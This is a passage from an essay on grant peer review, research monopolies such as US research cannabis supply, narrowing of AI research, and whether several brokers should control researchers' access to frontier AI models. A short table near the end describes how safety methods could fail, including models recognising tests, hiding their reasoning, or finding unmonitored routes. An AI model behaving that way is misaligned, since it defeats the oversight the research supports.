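A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance. Panel members could easily have come away thinking they had found the right answer, even though another panel had reached a different one.

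All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other, which is harder than picking out bad ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) found that pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether weaker applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Chance could explain part of that gap. If reviewers consider only a fifth of applications fundable, two reviewers choosing at random will agree on most of the rejections and few of the approvals. Agreement was also low in a later experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, even though half of them had not won funding.

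Reviewers for some funders agree more often. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which covers a European Union scheme for researchers, reports very high agreement, even between experts who hadn't yet discussed a proposal. The procedures and statistics differ from the American ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that low agreement isn't inevitable. It is less clear how to reproduce that result. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, looked for explanations in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested factors such as reviewers' experience and expertise, and most of the effects they found were small.

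A broker could simply use more reviewers. Researchers often describe reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals and not between reviewers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites figures of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation. If one reviewer's reliability is ρ, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

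kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between reviewers' scores (ρ) is 0.2, the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of only 0.43, and it takes 16 reviewers to reach 0.8. Few brokers could find 16 people qualified to judge an experiment on a frontier model's internals.

### Can reviewers pick the winners?

Reviewers could disagree a lot and still be right on average. An analysis of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 supports this view. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, which ranks it against others that the same panel reviewed, and lower scores are better. Among grants from the same panel and year whose holders had similar publication records, careers and institutions, a score about ten points worse went with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. It also went with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%, the strongest link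 in the analysis, which is evidence that panels can recognise exceptional work.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20 percentiles, because applications outside that range now rarely win funding. Within that range, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the score would identify the more cited grant 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

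The two results are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile point was associated with about ten fewer citations, so a ten-point difference corresponded to nearly 100 citations on average. But their model's predictions for individual grants were typically off by about 600 citations. A signal that weak can still be quite useful to a funder that makes thousands of awards, but a broker with two places to fill would gain little from it. Fang and colleagues also couldn't adjust citations for the year of the award, and differences between years and fields add noise that no reviewer could have predicted, so the 1% figure probably understates reviewers' ability somewhat.

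Neither analysis can show whether reviewers mark down novel research, because both cover only funded grants. If panels had rejected the most original proposals, those proposals wouldn't be in the data.

### Unusual proposals and critical experts

The best-known experiment on novelty took place at an American medical school. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues recruited 142 researchers to score 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its subject keywords, which a librarian had assigned, had never appeared together in the medical literature.

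Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so the results are strong evidence about the effect of expertise. Those whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more faults. The finding complicates the case for specialist brokers, whose reviewers might be the harshest judges of their own field. If every proposal in the field lost a point, the ranking within it wouldn't change, but fewer proposals would reach a fixed pass mark and the field would lose out when competing with others for the same places.

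The evidence about novelty is weaker because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues compared different proposals and adjusted for the author's record, the topic and the presentation. After those adjustments, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Without them, the difference was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They argue that the adjustments are needed to make the proposals comparable, and that adding more adjustments generally increased the penalty. But the adjusted estimate is based on at most 72 proposals from the host university, and I am wary of a result that depends so heavily on the choice of adjustments.

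Even in the adjusted figures, scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals and fell mainly among the most novel fifth, so the figures don't show a general dislike of new ideas. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that very novel projects are worse on average, in which case the reviewers would have been right to mark them down.

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested how reviewers respond to each other's scores. In two grant competitions, 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals. Most of them then saw invented scores that supposedly came from other experts, and could change their own. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to theirs, those who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

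Reviewers who had started with a very high score could hardly be shown a higher one, so the two groups weren't fully comparable. Among reviewers with middling scores, who could have been shown either higher or lower ones, those shown lower scores came down by 0.63 on average and those shown higher scores went up by 0.56, a difference well within the margin of error. Adjusting for the original score and the reviewer widened the gap again. The written comments support the idea that criticism is more persuasive than praise, since reviewers who saw lower scores more often reassessed the proposal's merits and tended to look for further weaknesses.

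Lane and colleagues infer that sharing scores favours projects with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. That would hurt unusual research if its weaknesses are easier to see, which seems likely when nobody has tried the method before. But they didn't measure how risky the projects were, so the harm to unusual research is an inference. Their direct finding, about how panels share information, is another reason for a broker to collect reviewers' verdicts before they talk to each other.

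### Backing people instead of projects

Funders also differ in what they ask reviewers to judge. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, with accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. The institute funds a person for several years, tolerates early failure and lets its investigators change direction. The NIH grants paid for a project the scientist had described in advance, and renewal depended on results within a shorter period.

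The Howard Hughes investigators went on to produce heavily cited papers at a much higher rate and moved into new topics more often. They also produced more papers that did badly by the standards of their earlier work, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks.

The institute chooses scientists it expects to do brilliant work, and they might have flourished on NIH money too. To address this, Azoulay and colleagues drew their comparison group from winners of prestigious early-career awards, gave more weight to those whose records resembled the investigators', and compared how each group's output changed over time. This accounts for differences visible in a scientist's record, but not for promise that the selectors noticed in an interview or a half-finished project. The institute's support also came with prestige and generous funding, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of freedom.

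An access broker could borrow part of this approach by giving a laboratory a year's allowance of computing time on an AI model and letting it choose its own questions. The broker would still have to vet each experiment for safety, but the laboratory would no longer have to persuade a panel that every idea was promising.

### More brokers or different rules?

If panels are cautious, several brokers that use the same reviewers and criteria will be cautious too. A team refused on merit could try another broker and might well be accepted, since the mock NIH panels agreed no better than chance. A second try helps with random error, but where places are scarce, an unusual proposal would start at the same disadvantage in every competition. A broker with different criteria, such as one that judged a laboratory's record or set out to fund neglected questions, would help it more.

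A single broker could also change how it combines reviewers' scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that agencies typically use a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. A proposal rated 7, 7 and 7 beats one rated 10, 9 and 1, even though two reviewers thought the second was outstanding. A broker that let each reviewer champion one proposal a year would sometimes choose the second.

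Fang and colleagues suggest a lottery. Reviewers would identify the top 20% of applications, and the funder would choose among them at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison paper *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, Pier and her co-authors also favour eliminating the weaker proposals and drawing lots among the rest.

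A lottery discards whatever the reviewers knew. If applications were spread evenly over the top 20 percentiles and there was money for half of them, choosing at random would make the average funded score five percentile points worse. Based on the larger NIH analysis, the funded research would then get about 8% fewer citations. This seems a tolerable loss in exchange for less bias and less reviewing.

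The lottery also helps only the proposals that reach the draw. Suppose 40 projects pass a safety check, eight of them are unusual, and there is room for ten. A draw among all 40 would admit two unusual projects on average. If reviewers first removed half of the ordinary projects and six of the eight unusual ones, the average would fall to about 1.1. A broker that wants a lottery to counteract its reviewers' caution should therefore let them remove only projects with serious flaws.

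Reserving two of the ten places for unusual work would guarantee as many unusual projects as the full lottery, and the broker could still choose the best of them. Lane and colleagues note that governments and foundations have usually responded to complaints about caution by creating separate funds for risky projects. The NIH has such a programme, which paid for the research on mock panels. It would be hard to decide what counts as unusual. Applicants will describe routine work as radical if that gets them a place, and a panel filling the reserved places may still prefer the least unusual proposals. Applicants would find it harder to manipulate a keyword measure like Boudreau and colleagues', though they could learn to do so.

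### The NIH moves to a single review office

The NIH recently replaced many review offices with one. Until 2025 it had 24, according to *One Year Later* (Reed, 2026), a post by the acting head of the agency's Center for Scientific Review. The Center handled most applications, and 23 of the institutes that award the money ran their own offices. In March 2025 the NIH announced that the Center would take over all first-round review. The agency expected to save more than $65 million a year and said the change would remove bias, while critics feared layoffs and political influence, according to *NIH moves to centralize peer review operations for grants and research* (Axios, 2025).

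The case for efficiency looks good. The institutes' offices had reviewed about 23% of applications with about half of the review staff. The Center took on roughly 30,000 more applications a year, standardised its procedures and planned 52 new standing panels, mostly by splitting overfull ones. It also had to recover from a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025. Jacobson (2026), in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, says that more than 32,000 applications were waiting when staff returned, and that the agency cancelled more than 500 meetings. The Center finished the round by 11 February, which Reed credits partly to having everyone in one organisation. But panels discussed only 30–35% of applications instead of about half, according to UIC's *NIH Updates* (2026). Applications in the middle third could still win funding without a discussion.

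The NIH also said that wider competition would help it find the most innovative ideas. Reed's account of the first year covers staffing, speed and procedures, but doesn't measure whether the funded research became more or less novel. The reform may have had little effect on novelty, because it centralised the administration of review much more than the judgment. One office now runs many panels, but each proposal still goes to only one of them.

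Anyone who measures the effect later will have to separate it from other changes. In November 2025, the NIH adopted a funding strategy that weighs peer review alongside health priorities, the state of the workforce and the available money (NIH, 2025). The following August, it proposed reporting review results in three broad categories, according to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). The White House budget office had meanwhile proposed a rule that would make peer review advisory and have senior appointees use their own judgment. *The Quiet Attack On Science*, from the campaign site 27 UNIHTED, describes the aim as replacing scientific review with political decisions. Discoveries in Health Policy is more cautious, noting that the NIH's own proposal doesn't call for appointees to overrule scientists.

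Broad categories are close to what Fang and colleagues recommended, since they stop officials from treating tiny differences in score as meaningful. But there still has to be a way to choose among proposals in the same category. A lottery would give an unusual proposal the same chance as any other, whereas an official would favour it only if it suited their priorities.

### Blame for approvals, silence about refusals

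Access reviewers have stronger reasons for caution than grant reviewers. When a funded project fails, the funder loses some money, but everyone expects some failures. When a grant panel rejects a good idea, the scientist may find money elsewhere and prove the panel wrong. A team refused access to an unreleased model usually can't do the work anywhere else, so a wrong refusal stays hidden. But if an approved team leaks the weights, people will ask who approved the team.

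Let q be the chance that a project turns out to be dangerous, G the benefit if it is sound and H the harm if it is dangerous. A broker that counts both fully should approve the project when (1 − q)G is greater than qH, or

q < G / (G + H)

If the harm from a disaster would be ten times the benefit of a discovery, the broker should accept a risk of up to about 9%. A reviewer who expects all of the blame for a disaster but only a tenth of the credit for a discovery will accept a risk of at most about 1%, and so will wrongly refuse every project whose risk is between 1% and 9%.

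This would hurt unusual projects most. Reviewers can point to years of uneventful experience with a familiar experiment, but a new method has no record, so it is much harder to persuade anyone that its risk is below 1%. An access panel could therefore turn down novel work even if its members had nothing against novelty. Some of that caution would be justified, because a new way of altering a model may be more dangerous than an old one.

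Separate panels for safety and scientific merit would at least stop a project from losing points twice for being unfamiliar. The broker could also randomly admit a few projects that passed the safety check but failed on merit, and later compare their results with those of the projects it chose. This would provide some evidence about projects it wrongly refused, which the NIH analyses couldn't do.

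## Does a single gatekeeper narrow what gets studied?

A panel that distrusts novelty rejects unusual projects one at a time. A sole broker could have a wider effect, because researchers who learn what it approves may stop proposing anything else. The university team might drop its question about false answers and apply to study a topic it knew the broker favored. If enough teams did the same, most research would cover a few questions, rely on a few methods or datasets, or come from the same small group of people.

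The simplest way to measure narrowing is to see how evenly papers divide among topics. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers on four topics. If one topic gets 70 papers and the others get 10 each, the field is about as concentrated as one that splits its papers evenly between two topics. (Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives 1.9.) The Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for incomes, works for datasets too. If papers use dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and the average over n datasets is x̄, then

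G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

G is 0 when papers use every dataset equally and near 1 when nearly all of them use the same one. If papers use four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, G is 0.45, or 0.60 after a standard correction for small samples.

Neither calculation accounts for how different the topics are. The Rao–Stirling index does, by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them. Researchers can also count newcomers to a field. But all these measures describe published work, so they can't directly detect proposals that researchers never wrote.

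### Research cannabis from a single grower

For more than 50 years, the University of Mississippi was the only domestic source of cannabis that American scientists could legally study. It grew the cannabis under a contract with the National Institute on Drug Abuse, part of the National Institutes of Health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Enforcement Administration Set to Increase Registered Marijuana Manufacturers for Research Purposes* (2021). The Drug Enforcement Administration registered no other grower for research.

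The University of Mississippi couldn't ship cannabis to anyone without NIDA's authorisation. According to the Federal Register's *Lyle E. Craker; Denial of Application* (2009), the government supplied only researchers with NIH funding until 1999. After that, researchers with private money could buy cannabis at cost, but they needed a DEA registration, the FDA's agreement to any trial on people, and a favourable scientific review from a committee at HHS, the federal health department.

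The review criteria favoured studies of serious illnesses, conditions without other treatments, alternatives to smoking, and basic questions about the drug's effects and safety. There were scientific reasons for this. A 1999 report from the Institute of Medicine had concluded that smoked cannabis had little future as an approved medicine, because smoke is harmful and plants vary in composition. But a researcher who hoped to prove that report wrong had to request cannabis from a department that largely agreed with it.

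A NIDA official testified that the committee set a very low bar and that every project it approved got cannabis. Mary Ellen Bittner, the administrative law judge who heard the evidence, wasn't persuaded and concluded in 2007 that NIDA had refused to supply some researchers who already had DEA registration and HHS approval. She did find the quality of the cannabis generally adequate.

NIDA had earlier refused to support Donald Abrams, who wanted to test cannabis as a treatment for people with AIDS. According to an introduction to a reprint of an article by O'Grady (2020), NIDA's director told him in 1994 that his proposal had failed because the agency was "the National Institute on Drug Abuse, not the National Institute for Drug Abuse". The introduction's writer is openly hostile to NIDA. Abrams later got cannabis with NIDA's support by proposing to study its possible harms, specifically whether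 it was safe for patients taking HIV drugs.

### An application to become the second grower

In June 2001 Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied to grow cannabis for other researchers. His sponsor was MAPS, a nonprofit that wanted to turn the plant into a prescription medicine. A drug developer must run its trials on the product it intends to sell, but NIDA could supply cannabis only for research. Relying on a single source therefore discouraged drug development, even if NIDA never refused a request.

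The DEA took nearly three and a half years to propose refusing Craker's application, according to the ACLU's *In the Matter of Lyle Craker, A Timeline*. Bittner recommended approving it, but the DEA overruled her in 2009. The DEA then rejected Craker's request to reconsider, according to the Federal Register's *Lyle E. Craker, PhD; Order Regarding Officially Noticed Evidence* (2011). He lost in a federal appeals court in *Craker v. Drug Enforcement Administration*.

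The DEA argued that competition already existed, because Craker's university could bid for the Mississippi contract when it next came up. This is Demsetz's idea of competing for the right to be the only provider. Bittner replied that the bidding served NIDA's needs, while the question was whether every researcher with a legitimate need could get cannabis. Even if a new contractor had grown the plants, NIDA would still have decided who received them.

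The government also objected that a second source would let researchers get around HHS's policy on supplying cannabis, the same worry that broker shopping raises. Bittner thought that policy covered only the government's own cannabis.

The complaints continued after the court case. MAPS's *Memorandum in Support of Registration to Manufacture Marijuana* (2021) says that Mississippi couldn't meet the demand from FDA-approved studies, that researchers faced long delays, and that they had no other supplier when NIDA lacked the strain their protocol required. MAPS was arguing for its own supplier, so its account is partisan. However, the DEA counted eleven approved clinical trials of smoked cannabis between 2000 and late 2004, involving almost 500 people. Mississippi's stock in 2005 reached about 12% THC, the plant's main psychoactive compound, and its chief scientist said it could grow plants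 with 20% or more.

### Was the monopoly to blame?

Jim Hudson, a consultant, classified 3,269 cannabis research grants from 50 funders in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. O'Grady reports that they totaled $1.56 billion between 2000 and 2018, and that about half went to studying harms. NIDA alone provided just over $1 billion. Filter's *Follow the Money* reports that studies of harm received 20 times more funding than studies of the plant's medical use.

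That ratio leaves out treatments based on isolated compounds such as THC. The three countries spent $34 million on cannabis treatments in 2018, most of it on isolated compounds. Hudson classified the grants using his own judgment, and his figures exclude private research. But the emphasis on harm is too large for a few debatable classifications to explain.

The single grower is only one possible cause. NIDA describes its role as supporting research on drugs and drug abuse, so it would probably have spent heavily on studying harm even with twenty growers. Drug law also made it hard for researchers to gather evidence of medical benefit, because the United States placed cannabis in its most restricted category, for drugs with no accepted medical use.

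British funders didn't depend on Mississippi, yet they also spent most of their cannabis money on harms. This suggests that an emphasis on harm didn't require the monopoly, though Britain spent only $40 million over the 19 years, so a few large grants could have skewed how the money was divided. Canadian funders concentrated on the body's own cannabinoid system.

California is a better test because the funder changed while the grower stayed the same. In 1999 the state set up a programme to study medical uses of cannabis, with $9 million from its legislature. By April 2004, HHS had approved at least 17 of the programme's studies. A witness for Craker's side testified that every researcher in the programme who asked NIDA for cannabis received it. The single supplier therefore did provide cannabis for research on benefits when someone else funded the work. However, a state programme may have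 won approval more easily than a private group that campaigned against the supplier.

| Obstacle | What it restricted | Would a second grower have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Single grower | Choice of strains, speed of delivery, and development of a product for sale | Yes |
| HHS and NIDA control of supply | Studies they chose not to supply | Only if the grower could supply researchers without their consent |
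| Drug law | Research by anyone without DEA registration | No |
| NIDA's mission | Money for studies of benefit | No |

Ending the monopoly took years. The DEA announced in 2016 that it would allow more growers, but in May 2021 it still described Mississippi as the only approved supplier and said it would soon register others (DEA, 2021). Marijuana Moment's *Federal Marijuana Monopoly Finally Ends As Two Companies Harvest Cannabis* reported the first harvests by new growers. By June 2023 there were eight approved growers, according to the University of Mississippi's *University Awarded New NIDA Contract* (2023).

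The new system kept central control. Baldwin explains that the revised rules direct the DEA to take ownership and physical possession of the crop, even though several organisations can grow it. Mississippi's products under its 2023 contract included placebos, extracts rich in THC or CBD (another of the plant's compounds), and the pure compounds. It had begun developing more varied products in the previous decade, before it had competitors, so competition doesn't fully explain the variety.

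The new growers' effect on the choice of research topics would be hard to measure because funding sources were changing too. UNLV's *Legislative Funding October 2025* (2025) cites a study in which 17 of the 38 states with medical or recreational cannabis laws also had laws funding cannabis research. If studies of cannabis's benefits increase, state funding may be part of the reason.

An access broker could repeat the same mistake if it controlled both access to the models and the research money. A broker whose mission was to prevent catastrophes might approve tests for dangerous capabilities but see little reason to admit the university team. Letting researchers bring their own funding would help, as it did in California, provided the broker didn't require every project to serve its mission.

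### AI research narrowed without a central gate

AI research is a test of the opposite arrangement, since thousands of universities and companies choose their own topics without central approval. If having many decision-makers were enough to keep a field varied, AI research should have stayed varied as it grew.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for AI papers among 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020. They used software to sort the words in the abstracts into more than 550 topics, then measured diversity by how evenly papers covered the topics, how far apart the topics were, and a combination of the two. Evenness and the combined measure rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread, and stopped rising from 2017. The distance between topics levelled off earlier. The broad pattern held when they changed how they identified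 AI papers and topics, though some versions showed a decline.

Papers involving companies were less diverse than other papers on every measure, even when Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of equal size. Companies concentrated on subjects such as computer vision, language and online recommendations, and did relatively little work on health or ethics. Their papers received about twice as many citations, and the gap remained after adjustments for topic, year and the number of institutions involved. This citation gap may pull other researchers towards companies' interests.

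The evidence about individual organisations is weaker. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations in 18 ways, varying the diversity measure and the statistical adjustments. Only five comparisons showed companies to be clearly narrower by the usual statistical standard. Some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, seemed to be among the narrowest organisations, although the estimates were imprecise. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, so it can't show that companies caused the stagnation. The data also end before ChatGPT was released.

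Dataset use shows a similar pattern. AI researchers usually demonstrate progress by testing their methods on shared datasets, called benchmarks. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined 133 research tasks, such as face recognition, and calculated a Gini coefficient for how unevenly the papers on each task used different datasets. After adjusting for a task's size and age, it estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The median for 2020 was 0.60, the same as in the example with one dataset used 70 times and three used 10 times each. The increase was smaller in language research.

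Researchers had other datasets to choose from. In a typical task, more than 60% of the datasets in use were made for that task, yet more than half of the papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for over half of all the uses Koch and colleagues counted. Similarly, even if ten brokers offered access to ten different models, most researchers might still choose the one everyone else studied because it would be easier to compare results.

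Some of that concentration is useful. Koch and colleagues point out that a shared benchmark lets researchers compare methods and saves poorer institutions the cost of making their own. The risk is that a whole field inherits one dataset's faults. Face recognition research relied on only a few datasets, and the makers withdrew two of them, one after serious ethical violations.

### Do AI tools shrink or widen science?

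The largest of these studies, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), covers other sciences that use AI. Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and used a language model to identify about 311,000 that used AI. Another model represented each paper's title and abstract as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. Hao and colleagues then drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its furthest paper.

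This distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI work were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that researchers were building on the same popular result without engaging with one another. Individual scientists still had good reasons to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. Their teams had about 31% fewer junior scientists, which could mean fewer openings for newcomers, although the juniors who used AI became project leaders sooner.

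The 4.63% figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole shrank by that amount. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. The measure depends on the most distant paper in each batch, but AI research was also more concentrated by a second measure, how evenly papers spread across subjects. Hao and colleagues can't establish that AI caused the difference. They found almost no link between funders' priorities and where scientists adopted AI, and suggest that scientists went where there was plenty of data.

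AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to have broadened what researchers study. Researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions in July 2021. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then grew by 15–40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They have found no similar shift in early drug development so far.

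Research spread to neglected proteins even though a single company supplied those predictions. The company published them for everyone without asking how people planned to use them. The study of engineered mice similarly linked easier access terms to new researchers and new research directions. A sole supplier is therefore less likely to narrow research if it doesn't select projects by topic. An access broker can't publish an unreleased model, but it could vet projects for safety without favoring topics that interest it.

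### Gatekeepers without a gate

People can also narrow a field without formal power to refuse. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares research areas in which a leading life scientist died while still active with similar areas whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less relative to the comparison areas, while people who had never worked with the scientist published more. These newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

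Few of these scientists controlled grants or journals when they died, so deliberate blocking can't explain much of the effect. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Fewer of them entered fields where the scientist's close colleagues could influence publishing or funding. A broker that relied on a small circle of senior advisers could similarly discourage researchers from applying, even if its reviewers scored every proposal fairly.

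Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, was for years the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Critics worry that researchers adapt their plans to its staff's views about which risks matter, and that a group it rejects has few other donors of similar size to approach. The main defence is that it paid for this research when hardly anyone else would, so without it the field might have been smaller, not more varied. The criticism and the defence could both be true. If a sole access broker took its advice on priorities from a dominant funder, a team with an unfashionable question could lose its grant and its access for the same reason.

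Cost also excludes researchers, even when they don't need anyone's permission to use a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had made public, required at least $200,000 worth of processors. A university team that can't afford this will study a smaller model. Even a single broker could therefore widen the range of people doing this research if it provided computing power along with access.

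### Looking for the missing applications

To check whether it was narrowing the agenda, a broker could publish the topics of all the applications it received as well as those it approved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 applications in its first year concern how models work in general, and it approves two of them. Most of these applicants then give up, so in its third year the broker receives only four such applications and again approves two. The approval rate for this topic has risen from 10% to 50% only because fewer researchers apply.

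Teams that stopped applying might have left for other reasons, such as a better public model to study. To find out, the broker could ask researchers who never applied what they would have proposed, and track how many applicants were new each year. If several brokers used the same topic categories, they could see whether teams that had stopped applying to one were applying to another.

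## The diversification argument for several brokers

One of the topics that disappears from a sole broker's applications might have been the one that mattered. If nobody can tell in advance which line of research will make advanced AI safe, it seems sensible to pursue several at once, much as an investor buys shares in more than one company. The case for several brokers that rests on this idea has five premises:

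1. Nobody knows which approach to making AI safe will work.
2. The approaches would fail for partly different reasons.
3. Researchers need access to frontier models to pursue them.
4. Several brokers would back a wider spread of approaches than one broker would.
5. The wider spread is worth more than it costs.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second and third are partly true, and the fourth is the weakest.

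### Five approaches with a 10% chance each

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers could try five approaches and that each has a 10% chance of working. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If they all stand or fall together, trying five is no better than trying one, and the chance is 10%.

The five approaches' results are probably partly correlated. Suppose that with probability c all five succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. Then c is also the correlation between any two approaches' results, and the chance that at least one works is 0.10c + 0.41(1 − c).

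| Correlation between approaches | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 18% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even when the correlation between approaches is low, a shared obstacle can limit the chance that any of them works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some obstacle defeats every approach anyone has thought of, and that without the obstacle each approach has an independent 20% chance of working. Each approach then has a 10% chance overall, and the correlation between any two is only about 0.11. But the chance that at least one of the five works is 34%, and adding more approaches of the same kind can never raise it above 50%. With twenty fully independent approaches, each with a 10% chance, it would be 88%.

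The calculation also assumes that people will recognise the approach that works. If one approach works and another only appears to, and no test can tell them apart, a developer choosing between them has a 50% chance of picking the wrong one.

### Which approaches need a broker?

Current safety research includes approaches that need very different access and could fail in different ways.

| Approach | Access needed at the frontier | How it could fail |
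|---|---|---|
| Test how the model behaves in tempting situations | Black-box | The model recognises the test and behaves well |
| Read its chains of thought for signs of deception | Raw chains of thought | The written reasoning leaves out what drives the answer |
| Look for deception in its activations | Grey-box | A pattern found in older models is missing from newer ones |
| Retrain it to remove a harmful tendency | White-box | The tendency remains but shows up less often in tests |
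| Monitor its actions and limit what it can do | The developer's monitoring systems and procedures | The model finds a route that nobody monitors |

Some causes of failure would affect several rows at once. A model that detected when researchers were testing it could behave well, write innocent-looking reasoning and appear to have lost a harmful tendency. Limits on what the model can do might still hold, because they don't depend on its honesty. So the second premise seems right, as long as it includes the word "partly".

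The third premise is more true of some approaches than others. Researchers can run behavioural tests on a released model without a broker, but they need one to find out, as the university team wants to, whether methods for reading activations that worked on public models still work on the most capable ones.

### Paying for several prototypes

American military planners faced a similar choice between untested designs in the 1950s. In a study for RAND, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that the Air Force had most reason to run competing projects in parallel when it wanted a large technical advance, it was very unsure which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

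Nelson published a worked example in 1961, which Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design turns out to be a good one, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it takes another $100 million and 50 months. With n prototypes, the chance that none is good is 0.6ⁿ, so on average

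cost = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ (in millions of dollars)

time = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ (in months)

One prototype leads to an average cost of $90 million and an average time of 58 months. Two prototypes lower these averages to $88 million and about 51 months, so the second saves more money than it costs. A third raises the average cost to about $91 million and saves another four months. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best.

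Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. The Air Force could build a second only if the first disappointed, and a third only if the second did too. That would cost about $80 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but take nearly 66 months. Parallel research mainly saves time, which matters for AI safety if developers' models are improving quickly, since a method that arrives two years late may be for models nobody uses any more. Scherer's later calculations also support trying more approaches when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to succeed, both of which seem true here.

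### Dividing scientists between two methods

An air force can order several prototypes, but scientists mostly choose their own projects. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They all agree that method 1 is more promising than method 2. If they all use method 1 for that reason, and only method 2 works, none of them will find the structure.

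Kitcher asks how a ruler who controlled all the chemists would divide them. In one version, method i has a chance pᵢ of success with unlimited workers and a chance pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)) with n workers, where k measures how quickly extra workers help. To simplify the algebra, he assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. With N workers in total, the ruler should assign

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

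of them to method 1. Suppose there are 20 research teams, k is 0.2, and the methods' chances with unlimited workers are 50% and 30%. The ruler should put 11 teams on method 1 and nine on method 2, which gives a 70% chance of success. Putting all 20 on method 1 gives 49%.

The chemists could come close to this without a ruler if they cared more about winning a prize than about using the best method. Kitcher supposes that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize. As method 1 becomes crowded, some chemists can improve their chances of winning by switching to method 2. With the same numbers, they stop switching when 14 teams use method 1 and six use method 2, which gives the community a 68% chance of success.

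Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses similar reasoning to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that this rule allocates researchers efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. But Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this defence assumes findings will replicate, while the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating each other's work. The objection matters for safety research because a developer might rely on a lie detector that only one team had tested. A broker that wanted variety would still need to reserve some places for teams repeating other people's experiments.

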